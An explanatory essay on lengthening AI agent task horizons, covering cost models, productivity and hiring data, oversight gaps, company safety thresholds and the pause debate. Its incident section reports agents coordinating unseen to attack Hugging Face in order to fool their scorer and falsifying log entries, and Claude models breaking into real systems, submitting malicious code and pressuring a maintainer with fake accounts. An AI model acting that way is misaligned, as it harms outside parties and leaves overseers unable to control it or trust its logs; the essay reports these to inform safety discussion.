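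The formula assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at one task usually all succeed or all fail, so a company could keep paying for a project that the agent simply can't do. It would do better to let the agent try once and hire a person if the attempt fails. With H as the person's cost, the expected cost is then

C = a + wk + (1 − p)H

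At a 50% success rate and eight hours of checking, this comes to about $14,200, which is 41% less than hiring a person from the start. At 20% and 40 hours, it comes to $26,000, which is more than hiring a person. The agent is worth trying when p exceeds (a + wk)/H. That threshold is 9% with eight hours of checking and 28% with 40, so an unreliable agent can still save money if people can recognise its failures quickly.

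Reviewers won't recognise every faulty project. Suppose they accept all the sound projects and one in ten of the faulty ones. If agents succeed half the time, one in 11 accepted projects will be faulty. If agents succeed only a fifth of the time, that share rises to two in seven. One serious fault, such as an online shop selling the same item to two customers, could cost a company more than it saved by using agents.

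### More code, but fewer extra products

So far, AI has increased the amount of code much more than the number of finished products. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

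These results are compatible because a release needs a lot of work besides coding. If coding is a share s of the total work, AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s + s/2.8). A 30% rise implies that s is about 36%, in which case even instant coding would increase releases by only 56%. The calculation is rough because 180% is the top of the range and measures activity rather than speed.

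An agent that could carry out a whole project would escape this limit, since it would also test and revise the work and prepare it for release. But people still might not want the result. Demirer and colleagues found that downloads didn't rise in line with coding activity, so a lot of the extra code may have been of little use.

People's own estimates of their productivity don't establish how much economic value AI adds. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025. In a METR survey a year later, 349 technical workers reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, at the median, though METR saw reasons to doubt an effect that large. AI had improved between the two studies, but they also measured different things. METR distinguishes AI's effect on the tasks people already did, on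 the new tasks they take on because of AI, and on the value of their work. For example, a programmer may save a lot of time by using AI to build ten dashboards, but add almost no value if nobody would have paid for them.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. However, the task had an exact score and nobody worked without AI, so the trial measures the progress from one model to another, not the full benefit of using AI.

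### Jobs for young workers

If agents were replacing people, the first sign might be companies hiring fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, but total headcount has not fallen noticeably.

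Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). This suggests another explanation for the decline. According to an American report described in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The report attributes the gap to companies hiring fewer people, not to layoffs, and names AI only as a possible cause.

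These studies can't show what month-long autonomy would do, because no company has had it. When the French decline began, the best models could complete tasks of a few minutes at most. Any effect of AI on hiring must have come mainly from people using it for short tasks, or from employers' expectations about what it would do later.

As agents' horizons lengthen, they could affect different workers. Since a new employee takes about a month to become useful, an agent with a one-month horizon would compete most directly with new hires. Based on the cost calculations above, people who can judge finished work would probably become more valuable. Most of them learned that skill in junior jobs, so companies that stop hiring beginners may later run short of reviewers.

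### Why length matters for safety

METR began measuring task length because it was concerned about safety, mainly cyberattacks and faster AI research. Both usually involve long projects. An intruder has to find a way into a network, learn how it works and avoid discovery. A researcher has to run experiments and use each result to choose the next. An AI that could only do hour-long parts of this work would need skilled people to connect them, while one that could do month-long projects might not.

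More steps also give an agent more chances to do something harmful. If it breaks an important rule once in 10,000 steps, the chance of at least one violation is 1% over 100 steps, 39% over 5,000 and 99% over 50,000. An agent can fix a coding error the next day, but it can't take back a leaked password, so a project can pass every test and still cause harm.

Real agents seem more likely to break rules when they are stuck, so an easy project is safer than this calculation suggests and an impossible one is more dangerous.

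Long projects are also harder to supervise. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) describes an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to review, and people who stop doing the work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Even if the average OpenAI researcher could review work ten times as fast as agents did it, checking all of it would take more than four and a half hours a day.

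Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave extensive logs, that companies can monitor them continuously in a way that employees would not accept, and that AI can help with the reviewing. A month of an agent's work could be easier to audit than a month of a person's, if the logs are accurate and someone acts on them.

Faster AI research would make all of this more urgent. METR notes that some economic models predict that automated research could compress many years of progress into months. Megan Kinniment told *IEEE Spectrum* that progress could be dangerous without being explosive, because it could still become much harder to control. For example, if time horizons double every 3.6 months, as they have recently, and a safety study takes six months, the newest models will have horizons about three times as long as those in the study by the time it comes out.

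### The attack on Hugging Face

In May 2026 METR published a study of the strongest models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

Two months later, agents at OpenAI spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research,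 spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it.

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for a way to fool the program that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. The incident resembles the cheating that METR found in its own tests, except that this time the agents attacked another company's computers to do it.

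It also suggests that limiting how long each agent runs is not enough. No agent had to manage the whole operation, because the agents divided up the work and left their results for others to use. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done even with a very long run. But the limits did help, because activity fell sharply once many of the runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified.

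OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Reviewers also couldn't fully trust the logs, because about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained entries that agents had successfully falsified, though only on a small scale.

Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models believed they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, another Claude model submitted malicious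 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that telling the model the target was real did not make it attack less often.

All these incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, which steer agents towards attacks, so they are weak evidence about how often an agent would attack outsiders while building ordinary software. They are better evidence that developers can lose track of what agents are doing, since specialists ran the tests.

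OpenAI responded with a 37-page technical report and gave the outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI could redact what the investigators published, and their work did not cover its plans to prevent another attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. Agents would still have a reason to look for a way around stronger barriers whenever a task turned out to be impossible.

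### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

The large AI companies have written safety frameworks, policies that name abilities dangerous enough to require stronger protections. Two kinds of threshold matter for long projects. One concerns what an AI can do on its own. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, included a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The other concerns how much AI speeds up research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) put AI in its highest risk category for self-improvement if it could make a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

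A company can test a model's autonomy before putting it to use, but the tests become unreliable for long tasks, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. A speed-up in research is closer to the actual danger, but it shows up in the data only after it has begun. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) therefore proposes that companies watch for early warning signs and pause development if they see them, unless the right protections are already in place.

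Anthropic's current policy, as Cotra summarises it, bases the threshold on research speed. To reach it, the company must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs.

In November 2026, several assessments of whether Anthropic had reached the threshold appeared within about a week:

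- Early in the month, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 6 November, Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it already, judging by METR's assessment.
- Around 9 November, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 said that this model did not meet it, though the company was uncertain.
- On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

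Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic and Cotra now agree that the company has crossed the threshold. The remaining dispute is whether progress so far would be enough without the forecast.

METR's estimate of 1.9 is just short of a doubling, but its margin of error extends well above two, so the measurements alone don't show whether the first condition is met. On the second condition, Tadepalli calculates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, in which case AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of less than 1.5. But the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, which is a much easier standard to meet.

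Companies also judge themselves against these thresholds, and outsiders have disagreed with them before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey the report relied on provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

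Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop development. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the version of Anthropic's policy from earlier in 2026, acknowledges a move away from "hard commitments". It adds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if its rivals didn't keep similar ones.

### Continue, slow down or pause

Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes the case for continuing AI development in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he counts lost lives among the harms of delay. Research on a disease involves many long projects, so agents that could do a month of work without help would be far more useful for it than agents that could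 do an hour.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because careful developers can make the risks very small. Amodei still wants progress to slow down, and he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside audits and independent evaluators with employee-like access. The laws would also limit the use of AI to improve AI and the overall pace of development.

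After training each model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Critics consider this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and wants Anthropic to stop the car. He imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days.

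The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research 1.8 times as fast as the old one, as in METR's pilot, waiting 14 days for it delays progress by only about six days. Over six generations, the delay adds up to a little over five weeks. With waits of 60 to 90 days, it would be five to eight months. These figures extend one small trial to all of AI research, but they show that a waiting period delays progress by much less than its own length.

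Others want a full pause. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks that AI systems could take control from humans within six to 12 months. According to Mowshowitz, he wants a pause until security and alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) are in much better shape. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then negotiating an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind China.

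Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country can't be enough. Amodei seems to think careful work during a modest slowdown could be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

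Agents could speed up safety research, since much of it also consists of long projects. But Chan and colleagues warn that safety research may be harder to speed up than research on capabilities, because safety is harder to measure. A program can score how well a model writes code, but it can't easily distinguish a model that has stopped misbehaving from one that has only learned to hide it. If agents remain much better at checkable tasks than at open-ended ones, they will speed up capabilities research before safety research.
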